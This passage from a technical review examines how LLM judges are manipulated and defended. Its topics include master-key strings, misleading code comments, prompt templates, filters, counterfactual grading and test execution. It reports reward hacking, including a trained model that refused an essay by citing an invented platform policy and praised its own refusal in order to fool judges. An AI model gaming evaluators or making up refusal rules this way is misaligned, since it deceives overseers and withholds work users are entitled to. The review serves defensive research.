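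Yin and colleagues reply that bias is a different kind of error. They argue that a biased judge already has the knowledge to decide fairly but doesn't use it by default, and that a prompt about bias makes it do so. Huang and colleagues allow for this possibility, acknowledging that models can recognise inappropriate content better than faulty reasoning and that self-correction has improved the style and safety of responses.

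The authority failures partly fit the reply, since the critic had the knowledge to recognise the claims as false, but they also show that this knowledge isn't enough. The distinction is harder to maintain for verbosity and formatting because those tests use mathematics problems. A judge that picks a long wrong solution over a short correct one may be biased towards length, or it may have failed to solve the problem. If the second pass helps by letting the model calculate, it is correcting reasoning after all.

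Results from newer models also weaken the original objection. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that revision without outside feedback improved average performance on all their benchmarks. The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 78.6% to 92.7% on logic puzzles in which a solution must satisfy a list of conditions. On hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. This suggests that self-critique will help judges more with factual questions, which most of Yin and colleagues' tests use, than with essays.

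It is less clear whether stronger models benefit more from self-critique. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, perhaps because their errors were shallower. Yin and colleagues' results show no such pattern. Self-critique closed a net 35% of the gap to a perfect score for Claude, 26% for gpt-oss-120b and 38% for Gemma.

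One of the two conditions Huang and colleagues also set for a fair test of self-correction is that the first prompt should contain as much guidance as the critique, because otherwise the extra guidance could explain the gain. Yin and colleagues' experiment meets this condition, though not the other, by comparing self-critique with the warning. Self-critique did better in 15 of 21 combinations.

The other condition is that the methods should use about the same amount of compute. Self-debiasing uses three calls, while the ordinary prompt and the warning use one each. Huang and colleagues showed why this matters with a method in which copies of a model debate each other. With nine responses, the debate method solved 83.0% of word problems, while a majority vote over nine independent responses solved 88.2%.

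Yin and colleagues didn't compare self-critique with a vote or with any other use of the extra calls. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested nine ways of reducing bias, none of them self-critique. One combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric, called the judge only twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points. The two papers used different tests, so this doesn't show that the method is better than self-debiasing, but self-debiasing needs to outperform methods like this one.

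### No attacker aimed at the critique

Yin and colleagues tested only biases introduced by fixed edits. For the three new sets, Llama 3.3 70B followed a standard prompt without seeing how the judge or the critic responded. No attacker revised an answer after the critic caught it, so the results don't show how well self-debiasing would work against an adaptive attacker or a model trained on the judge's rewards.

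The authority failures suggest what such an opponent could exploit. A wrong answer survives if the critic can produce an innocent reason for choosing it, and training would reinforce any wording that leads the critic to do so. The critic also reads the same text as the judge, so the same manipulation could affect both. Even text that only looks like reflection can influence a verdict. When Wang and colleagues inserted a phrase imitating hesitation between two answers, DeepSeek models became more likely to prefer the later one.

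Success against fixed biases doesn't show that prompting a judge to look for deliberate attacks will work. A direct test of self-debiasing could train an attacker like the one in SafeReview and reward it only when the judge keeps the wrong verdict after critiquing it. The test should also train the same attacker against the warning alone, since the critique might lose its advantage over the warning once an attacker can adapt to it.

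## Asking a judge to reason step by step or look for attacks

Self-debiasing makes three changes at once: the critic reasons at length, its prompt names something to look for, and the judge reconsiders its first verdict. An operator can make each change separately by having the judge write out its analysis before deciding (longer reasoning), telling it to watch for manipulation (an explicit warning), or returning its verdict for checking (a second pass). In the proposals for code judges by He and colleagues, the chain of thought for security also combines longer reasoning with a warning, and the self-correction cycle adds a second pass.

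### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

A judge that answers only YES or NO gives its verdict in a single token, and a short string can be enough to change that verdict. A judge prompted to give reasons first has to write down the response's final answer and compare it with the reference. A blank response has no final answer to write down, which should expose the problem.

However, the reasoning comes from the same input as the verdict. If $x$ is everything the judge reads, $r$ is the reasoning it writes and $y$ is the verdict, then

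$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid r, x)$$

The manipulated text is part of $x$, so it appears in both factors. It can distort the reasoning, or the conclusion that the judge draws from sound reasoning. A critic that checks the verdict usually reads $x$ too, and adding a warning to $x$ leaves the manipulated text in place. Several experiments have compared better instructions with the alternative of removing something from $x$.

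### Step-by-step reasoning with a vote

Zhao and colleagues tested longer reasoning on their ten master keys, the strings that contain no answer. They told four judges to explain their comparison step by step, collected five verdicts on each response and took the majority. The table shows the average FPR with the ordinary prompt, then with reasoning and voting. The overall averages for the Llama judges with reasoning are calculated from the published rates for individual strings.

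| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
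| AIME | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Average | 66.8% → 50.9% | 12.6% → 40.4% | 80.6% → 69.4% | 76.9% → 41.5% |

Three of the four judges improved on average, but all three still accepted more than 40% of the empty responses. Adding reasoning more than tripled the FPR of Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the safest of the four.

Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning and voting separately, but voting probably contributed little. If a judge accepts a bad response 30% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 16% of the time, and if the judge's rate is 70%, the majority's is 84%. Voting therefore makes the judge's more probable verdict even more likely. The ordinary prompt was run at a setting that returns the more probable verdict anyway, so voting without reasoning would mostly have given the same results.

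When asked to reason step by step, all four judges did worst on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that are the easiest of the mathematics questions. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suspicion that some judges solve the problem themselves. The prompt may encourage this, and on an easy problem the judge's own answer will usually match the reference. General-Verifier failed similarly in the AdvJudge-Zero training runs, supplying missing answers in its own reasoning.

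Other tests of longer reasoning also disagree. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models that reasoned before answering with the same kind of model answering directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate, and when one answer was padded, they were 83.5% consistent, compared with 73.9% for the judges that answered directly. Showing a judge seven worked examples instead of letting it reason took 4.5 times as much computation and gave less than half the gain in accuracy.

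*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found the opposite when the task was to recognise attacks. Every model tested did worse with reasoning switched on, measured by a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Some models were limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and others ran at the lowest effort setting, so longer reasoning might have helped. But reasoning seems more useful for comparing two answers than for spotting an attack, where there may be less to work out.

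Long output can also prevent a judge from giving a usable verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), an audit of code judges, found that one general-purpose Qwen judge gave its verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time. It often kept writing until it ran out of space. A small Qwen model specialised in code used the required form about 99% of the time.

### Taking the question away

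The most effective prompt change Zhao and colleagues tried was to delete the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without question | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
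| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Unlike asking for reasoning, leaving the question out of the prompt helped both judges on every test set. It also shortens the prompt. The results for mathematics support the idea that judges go wrong by solving the problem, since a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't seen. On NaturalReasoning, the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses. Either it could guess the question from the long reference answers, or something else also leads it to accept empty responses.

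Zhao and colleagues report only FPRs for this test, so we don't know how many correct answers the judges would reject without the question. They would probably reject some. If the reference answer is "B" and the response spells out what option B says, a judge needs the question to see that they match. Zhao and colleagues recommend omitting the question for mathematics and urge caution elsewhere. The method also requires a reference answer, so it doesn't work for a judge that reviews a paper or checks a program against a description of the task.

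### Writing test cases before judging code

Moon and colleagues asked all their code judges to reason step by step, and the misleading comments and random variable names described earlier still affected them. The study didn't compare these judges with ones that answered directly, so it isn't clear whether reasoning made the effects smaller or larger.

They also tried a more demanding prompt on one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Python programs. The judge had to write test cases first and then use them to assess the program. It did not run the tests but had to predict what the program would do, which is a much weaker check.

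| Edit to the program | Wrong programs accepted, ordinary prompt | With test cases | Correct programs accepted, ordinary prompt | With test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 30.3% | 79.7% | 63.8% |
| Comment claiming the code is correct | 48.2% | 37.0% | 88.1% | 71.9% |
| Random variable names | 48.2% | 37.7% | 84.3% | 69.5% |
| Comment misdescribing the task | 23.5% | 26.8% | 68.8% | 60.5% |

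The edits affected the verdicts less when the judge wrote test cases. A comment claiming the code was correct raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7. But the judge also became stricter, and it rejected more than a third of the correct programs even when they were unedited. Its average accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

The judge that wrote test cases gave more stable verdicts, but its strictness made it worse overall at telling correct programs from wrong ones. With the flattering comment in place, the ordinary judge accepted correct programs 40 points more often than wrong ones, while the judge that wrote test cases had a gap of only 35 points. The ordinary prompt had the wider gap under all six edits that Moon and colleagues tried, so an operator who looked only at how far the verdicts moved would have chosen the worse judge.

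### Telling a judge to distrust comments, or hiding them

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies LLMs that check code for security vulnerabilities. It reviews an experiment called ALIBI, in which false safety claims in code comments, including invented reports from security tools, helped vulnerable code evade detection. Separating the code from comments that the model couldn't verify was a better defence than simply telling the model to distrust them.

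A similar defence worked for the descriptions that developers attach to proposed code changes. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that misleading descriptions caused LLM reviewers to miss known vulnerabilities, and that redacting the descriptions recovered all the relevant missed detections. Both defences removed text from the input, so they did not depend on the model's own judgement, which was unreliable. Removing text doesn't help with misleading variable names or unused functions, though, and a reviewer who has to assess documentation needs the comments.

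Misleading comments may affect the strongest models less. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment by Thornton in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models. That experiment used only 100 samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

A warning can also make the judge suspicious of everything. *Trusting the Tool* describes how Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models the same functions with different information about the author, the task or an earlier analysis. This information mostly changed how willing the models were to call code vulnerable, and had less effect on how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) suggests using such cues deliberately, since describing the author as a first-time contributor might make a model more alert. But if a warning works in the same way, it will lower both the FPR and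 the TPR.

Models that look for vulnerabilities already tend to report them too readily. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the frontier models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of safe code. Claude Opus 4.7 called 64.7% of all samples vulnerable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%. An accept-or-reject judge that behaved like this would reject a lot of good work. Too little suspicion is also harmful, because a faulty judge can give false assurance that hides a real security flaw, as Al Masoud and colleagues point out.

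These experiments mostly test whether a program is vulnerable, not whether its author is trying to manipulate the judge. A secure program can still contain a comment that misleads a judge about whether the program works. A prompt for security analysis therefore has to specify which of the two the judge should look for, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

The order of the analysis may matter more than its length. According to *Trusting the Tool*, models looking for signs of poor design in code accepted false premises in the prompt unless they had to reason from the evidence first. It also cites work showing that models often give invented or unverifiable reasons for correct verdicts on vulnerabilities. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't prove that the judge examined the code.

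### Reasoning judges as a source of rewards

The most demanding test of longer reasoning is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used judges to train other models on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the standard of quality, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores.

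Some of these judges gave only a score. Others learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then graded the trained models on 1,000 new requests. If gpt-oss-120b's scores fell while the training judge's scores rose, the model had learned to exploit the training judge.

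With every judge that gave only a score, the trained models eventually earned nearly perfect rewards while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters. Penalising drift from the starting model didn't help. Neither did giving the 14B judge a list of criteria for each request, although the list raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

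With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, by contrast, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. An ordinary test would not have predicted this, because the 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than the 14B score-only judge did (85.9 compared with 87.8).

Reasoning alone did not protect a judge from exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained an 8B reasoning judge with reinforcement learning only, without showing it gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Its agreement was 86.0, almost the same as the successful 4B judge's, but the models trained with it learned to exploit it. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before the score were exploited more than those that wrote about 200, and neither did as well on average as those that wrote nearly 1,000.

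### What the trained models learned to exploit

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the high scores were undeserved. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the Llama model refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays that it had invented, and added what looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave this response 9 out of 9. All 100 responses they inspected used the same strategy.

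So reasoning prevented exploits that fooled only the small judge, and training continued until the model found one that also fooled the large judge, gpt-oss-120b. The large judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, which may reflect some real improvement, and then much faster. The small judge had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and probably inherited its weaknesses. If so, the two judges agreed late in training because they were making the same mistake.

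The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the Llama model 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compares two responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard questions, close to OpenAI's o3. This second model added requirements the user had never stated and met them, which made the other response look incomplete. For the hard questions, the benchmark prompts the judge to write its own answer first and to explain its verdict, so the exploit worked on GPT-4.1 despite longer reasoning.

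The experiment is also a hard test of explicit warnings. Liu and colleagues had seen manipulation in preliminary runs, so they marked where each response began and ended. They also told the judges to check whether a response was designed to win a high score and, if so, to consider it very poor. When gpt-oss-120b graded the refusal to write the essay, it concluded in its reasoning that the response contained no adversarial content.

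They then rewrote the prompt to target this strategy and added rules to the system prompt, which models are trained to prioritise. Several such attempts failed to make gpt-oss-120b recognise the manipulation. In the SafeReview experiment, a warning had prevented some false acceptances, but the attacker had not trained against a judge that received it. Here the warning was in place throughout training, and the model learned a strategy that worked despite it. A newer judge might recognise a false policy more easily, but training would then reward any other strategy that worked.

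### A second pass over the verdict

A second look has been used as a defence since at least 2024, when *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied it to chat models. A separate model, with no additional training, classified the user's request, the chat model's reply or both as safe or unsafe. The chat model Vicuna-7B had given harmful replies to 95% of requests with an optimised attack string attached, and the check reduced this to nearly zero.

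Brown and colleagues then optimised a string against the chat model and the checker together. The attack succeeded up to 59% of the time when Vicuna also served as the checker and saw only the request. The highest success rate was 10% when GPT-4 checked both request and reply, but this was a weaker test because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's weights. Hiding the request from the checker didn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker could ask the chat model to include in its reply the string that fools the checker.

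The checker also rejected 68% to 100% of harmless requests that had an attack string attached, depending on the model or service. This may be acceptable in a chat system, where the user can ask again, but not in a judge, which still has to accept good work with an attack attached.

The newer evidence for a second pass comes mainly from self-debiasing, which improved verdicts on fixed biases but was not tested against an attacker. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) uses a similar method for code, in which a model reviews code it has written and improves its security over three rounds. But a judge has to assess work that someone else may have designed to mislead it.

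No published study appears to have tested the full cycle on code judges, in which the judge gives a verdict, critiques it for signs of an attack and then revises it. The results on comments suggest that this cycle might work better if the critic received the verdict and a copy of the program without comments. The critic would then be free of the comments' influence, but something would still have to make the judge give the critique more weight than the comments in its final decision.

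## RobustJudge and external checks: built-in and outside defences compared

Most of the experiments so far tested either a change to the judge or a safeguard around it, which makes the two hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind AdvJudge-Zero, tested both under the same attacks in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They released their benchmark, RobustJudge, in June 2025 with seven defences and 12 models, and have since expanded it to eight defences and 13 models.

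### How RobustJudge measures an attack

RobustJudge has eight tasks: two on text (translation and summarisation), three on code (translation, summarisation and writing), and three on answering questions (logic, mathematics and general knowledge). Each item has a good reference answer and a deliberately poor one. The team had a small model, OpenChat-3.5, write the poor answers and checked by hand that they were poor. An attacker may change only the poor answer. Eight of the 15 attacks alter it in a fixed way, and the other seven search for wording that works.

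In the pairwise test, the judge compares the altered answer with the reference in both orders, and the attack succeeds whenever the judge fails to pick the reference. On translation, the strongest attack, which combines several kinds of planted text, succeeded 51% of the time on average. The judges therefore did no better than chance, since a judge that always picked the first answer would fail 50% of the time.

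In the scoring test, an attack succeeds if the following quantity is above zero:

$$\text{iSDR} = 0.1\,(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}) - (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score out of 10 and $e$ is an automatic measure of the answer's quality between 0 and 1. If an attack raises the score from 3 to 4 while quality falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the result is 0.15 and the attack counts as a success. The same combined attack succeeded 95% of the time on this test.

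That figure sounds worse than it is, because a score of 4 is still low. An attack can even count as a success when the judge lowers its score, as long as the measured quality falls further. In one test from an earlier version of the paper, 93% of attacks that emptied the answer counted as successes, although the judge's average score fell by about one point. These success rates are useful for comparing defences, but unlike an FPR, they don't show how many bad answers a judge would accept.

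Attack success also depends on the task. In the pairwise test, the average success rate across three attacks and four judges was 74% on code summaries and 70% on text summaries, but only about 30% on logic, mathematics and knowledge questions, where an answer is more clearly right or wrong. The rate also differed widely between judges. On mathematics, it was 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60% for Mistral-7B.

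### A specialised judge compared with GPT-4o

JudgeLM-13B, an open model fine-tuned for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate of the ten models compared, at 62.3%, while GPT-4o's was 71.3%. But GPT-4o had the lowest average iSDR, so attacks changed its scores more often than JudgeLM-13B's, though by less.

An earlier version of the paper gave JudgeLM-13B a rate of 69.0% and concluded that models trained for judging were the most robust. The latest version drops that conclusion. It finds no uniformly robust model family and no consistent advantage for reasoning models. Neither result is much evidence about adversarial fine-tuning, since JudgeLM's developers trained it to judge well rather than to resist attacks.

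### Finding a more robust prompt template

Al Masoud and colleagues highlight RobustJudge's finding that changing the prompt template can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The table shows average success rates for three attacks on translation. These rates are far lower than those in the main scoring test, so only the differences between templates are informative.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
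|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

Llama's rate differed by almost 42 points between Arena-Hard and Google Vertex, and by 73 points for one attack. Neither template is safer in general, since Arena-Hard was the best of the three existing templates for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Of the three, only Arena-Hard asks the judge to write its own answer before grading, but the templates differ in other ways too, so this may not be the cause.

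Li and colleagues created the optimised template by splitting nine common templates into six components: the judge's role, the instruction to score or compare, the request for its own answer, the criteria, the request for an explanation and the output format. They then used coordinate ascent, which improves one component at a time:

$$c_i \leftarrow \arg\max_{c_i} \; \mathcal{E}(c_1, \dots, c_i, \dots, c_6)$$

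The search holds five components fixed, tries alternatives for the sixth, keeps whichever gives the best result $\mathcal{E}$, and moves on to the next component. It can miss an improvement that requires changing two components together. The team started from Arena-Hard and went through the components three times, using one judge (OpenChat), one attack and Chinese-to-English translation. They then tested the resulting combination on other judges, two other attacks and five other language pairs.

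Averaged over the four judges, attacks succeed about 7% of the time with the optimised template, compared with 19% to 25% with the others. This is a large gain for a method that needs no training. On OpenChat, the judge used in the search, the template did worse than both Arena-Hard and Google Vertex, although the paper says it consistently beats existing templates. All the tests used translation tasks and similar attacks, so an operator with a different task would need to repeat the search.

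### Eight defences under the same attacks

Li and colleagues tested the defences on translation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time in the scoring test.

Three of the defences are forms of intrinsic hardening because they change the judge's instructions. Delimiters mark where the submitted answer begins and ends. Sandwich prompting repeats the instructions after the answer, and the instructional defence adds a warning. A fourth, adapted from StruQ, combines structured formatting with a filter that removes reserved markers from the answer.

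The other defences are external. A perplexity filter blocks text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, and the windowed version checks the text piece by piece. The LLM detector uses a model to check whether an answer contains an attack. Retokenisation splits the answer into different word fragments from those the judge would normally receive, which can break up an attack string.

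| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest work preserved | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | Very little |
| Sandwich prompting | 63.8% | 92.2% | Very little |
| Instructional warning | 61.8% | 93.0% | Very little |
| StruQ adaptation | 59.8% | 84.1% | Very little |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two perplexity calculations |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% | One calculation per window, plus one |
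| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One model call per answer |
| Retokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | Very little |

For the filters and the detector, the third column is the share of unattacked answers they let through. For the other defences, it measures how well the judge's scores on unattacked answers stay the same.

None of the three instruction changes reduced the attack success rate. The StruQ adaptation cut it by 6.5 points from a slightly higher starting rate. All the external defences cut it by more than half but did a lot of damage to honest work.

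The perplexity filter barely distinguished attacks from honest answers. It reduced successful attacks by 54% but blocked 57% of honest answers, so blocking answers at random would have worked about as well. The windowed version was only slightly better. The LLM detector was the only one of the three with much ability to tell attacks from honest answers. It also reduced successful attacks by 54%, but blocked 33% of honest answers.

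RobustJudge averages the remaining attack success and the loss of honest work into a single risk figure. The LLM detector had the lowest risk of the eight defences, at 30.3%. The same formula gives an undefended judge a slightly lower risk, 29.9%, because it loses no honest work. Whether any of these defences is worth using therefore depends on how much more an operator minds a successful attack than a rejected honest answer.

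Averages also don't show which attacks still work. In detailed results from an earlier version, retokenisation reduced the success rate of 12 of the 15 attacks to below 7%, but the combined attack still succeeded every time, so an attacker who knew about the defence would use that one.

Filters also have more general limits. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, filtering protected one judge but hardly helped another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that injection filters look for signs of a command, so they miss misleading content without one. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an optimised attack designed to look natural. Three detectors, two of which used perplexity, missed it between 40% and 100% of the time.

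RobustJudge provides evidence against relying on warnings and delimiters, but none of its eight defences retrains the judge. It therefore can't show whether a judge trained on attacks would do better than one protected by a filter.

The team also tested a judge that Alibaba sells as a cloud service. Standard attacks had little effect, which suggests that the judge has its own defences, but a more elaborate attack still raised its scores substantially. This was a single case study, so it does not show how often such manipulation would work.

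### Grading against a false answer

Filters look for signs of an attack in the text, whereas Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, look for them in the judge's verdicts. Their method grades an answer twice, first against the true reference and then against a deliberately false one. A correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If it passes both times, the judge can't be relying on the reference, and the system flags the answer as an attack.

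The method is meant for blind attacks, in which the verdict does not depend on the true answer $a$ once the question $q$ and the response $\hat{a}$ are fixed:

$$\text{verdict}(q, \hat{a}, a) \perp a \mid q, \hat{a}$$

The master keys that led to Master-RM are close to this description, since they earned a YES on questions with entirely different answers.

One test question is "Which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics?" The true reference is "Salt Lake City", and a false one could be "Penguin".

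| Response | Graded against "Salt Lake City" | Graded against "Penguin" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence naming Salt Lake City | Pass | Fail | Accept |
| "Denver" | Fail | Not needed | Reject |
| The question again, reworded | Pass | Pass | Flag as an attack |

The second grading is needed only for responses that pass the first, so the method at most doubles the number of calls.

Liu and colleagues used 600 questions from six datasets. Each question had a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack, which was a reworded copy of the question.

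| Judge | Attacks accepted, one grading | Attacks accepted, both gradings | Attacks flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 598 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 571 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 481 | 15 | 466 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 371 | 127 | 243 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 451 | 375 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the method detected 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of correct answers. With Llama, it wrongly flagged 63% of correct answers, so its reliability depends on how well the judge follows the prompt.

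The prompts make these results look better than they otherwise might. The first prompt tells the judge to accept a response that aligns with the question. A reworded question meets that criterion, so the prompt partly creates the weakness that the second grading detects. The second prompt explicitly states that rephrased questions should pass, so it works partly as a detector for this one kind of attack, and the results may not apply to other attacks.

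Attacks that work only some of the time are harder to catch. Suppose an attack makes the judge accept a response with probability $p$, whichever reference it sees, and the two verdicts are independent. The response then passes the first grading and escapes detection with probability

$$p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.95$ this is under 5%, but at $p = 0.5$ it is 25%. GPT-3.5 accepted 62% of the attacks in the first grading, so the formula predicts that 24% would escape, close to the actual 21%. The stronger models did better than the formula predicts, probably because the second prompt helped them recognise the attack.

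Liu and colleagues propose repeating the second grading with several false references to prevent false alarms when a false reference happens to resemble the true one. This would also give more chances to detect an attack.

The method can't detect manipulation that makes a wrong answer seem closer to the true reference than it is, because the judge rejects such an answer when the reference is "Penguin", just as it rejects a correct one. The method also needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for essays, paper reviews or most code judging.

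### Removing or isolating the author's text in code

In code, an ordinary parser can delete every comment without changing what the program does. Unlike a model, the parser can't be influenced by the comments' content. Four of the six kinds of edit that Moon and colleagues tested were comments, so this sanitising would have removed those four completely.

Stripping comments would not have made the judges accurate. Moon and colleagues removed the original comments from every program before adding their own, so their results for the programs they did not edit further show how the judges perform on code without comments. GPT-4o still accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs.

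Standard tools can remove many of the remaining unused functions, and a purifier such as EP-Shield can replace odd names. Error messages and other text that the program uses are harder to deal with because removing them could change its behaviour.

Isolation keeps the author's text but prevents it from influencing the verdict on the code. In one call, the judge receives only the code and decides whether it works. A separate call can be used to assess the documentation, including the comments. A fixed rule must then combine the two verdicts, because a final model that read everything would be exposed to the same text again.

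Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), whose *ALIBI* study favoured isolation over warnings, found that sanitisation also substantially outperformed prompt-level mitigations. However, they advise against deleting every comment because comments help models find vulnerabilities.

Commercial tools have not adopted this separation. According to the published peer review of *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, CodeRabbit, Qodo PR-Agent and GitHub's Copilot code review put the contributor's description of a change in the same prompt as the code. *Trusting the Tool* cites an experiment in which carefully refined descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems. Cruder descriptions sometimes backfired by drawing more scrutiny to the code.

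Isolation removes useful information when the author's text is true and relevant. For example, a comment may explain that other code has already checked an input, and a judge that doesn't see the comment may reject a safe function. The solution is to check the claim against the other code, which takes more work than reading the comment.

### Running the tests

Test results are evidence that the author's wording can't alter, provided the judge receives the actual results from a source the author doesn't control. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that in one experiment, official test results led five of six LLM reviewers to reject fewer acceptable patches, and two of them then judged every patch correctly. In another experiment, only telling two judges that all the tests had passed had no significant effect. An operator can automatically reject any program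 that fails a test, so that the judge can't ignore the failure.

Tests are better at showing that a patch is wrong than that it is right. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines 1,000 generated patches for 50 bugs. Of the 504 patches that passed tests for the original bug, an LLM judge rejected 219, or 43%, for reasons such as being incomplete, leaving the root cause in place or introducing new problems. Some of these rejections were mistakes. In five cases, the judge mentioned compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed. But even if many more rejections were wrong, the tests evidently missed some real faults.

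Good tests also take a lot of work to prepare, which is one reason developers began using LLM judges for code. Having a model write the tests takes less work but is unreliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines programming tasks whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem. Language models wrote extra tests to close these loopholes, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective, usually because they rejected a solution known to be correct.

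In the same experiment, having an LLM judge read the new tests was a poor substitute for running them, even though the tests themselves could be wrong. The judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired by the tests, but running them confirmed only one repair. Across 168 comparable cases, the judge's agreement with execution was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.41.

### How much a second layer adds

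Since no single defence is sufficient, operators often combine several. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and the judge behind it also misses 10%. Multiplying the two gives 1%, but this assumes that the attacks the filter misses are no harder for the judge than any others. The general formula for two defences with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

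where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 10%, this becomes $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attacks.

| Relationship between misses (invented figures) | Attacks the filter misses | Of those, attacks the judge also misses | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ($\rho = 0$) | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared ($\rho = 0.3$) | 100 | 37 | 3.7% |
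| Identical ($\rho = 1$) | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Even a modest correlation nearly quadruples the number of successful attacks. In the last row, the second defence stops no attacks that the first one misses, and neither would a third with the same weakness.

When both layers are language models, their errors are probably somewhat correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that models often agree on incorrect answers, so adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also notes that LLM checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check.

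Using several models can still help. Al Masoud and colleagues review an experiment in which attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven different models reduced attack success to between 10% and 19%. But seven models cost about seven times as much to run as one.

Tests and judges are likely to fail for different reasons. A misleading comment can lead a judge to the wrong verdict but has no effect on a test. A judge may also reject an incomplete patch that passes a narrow test.

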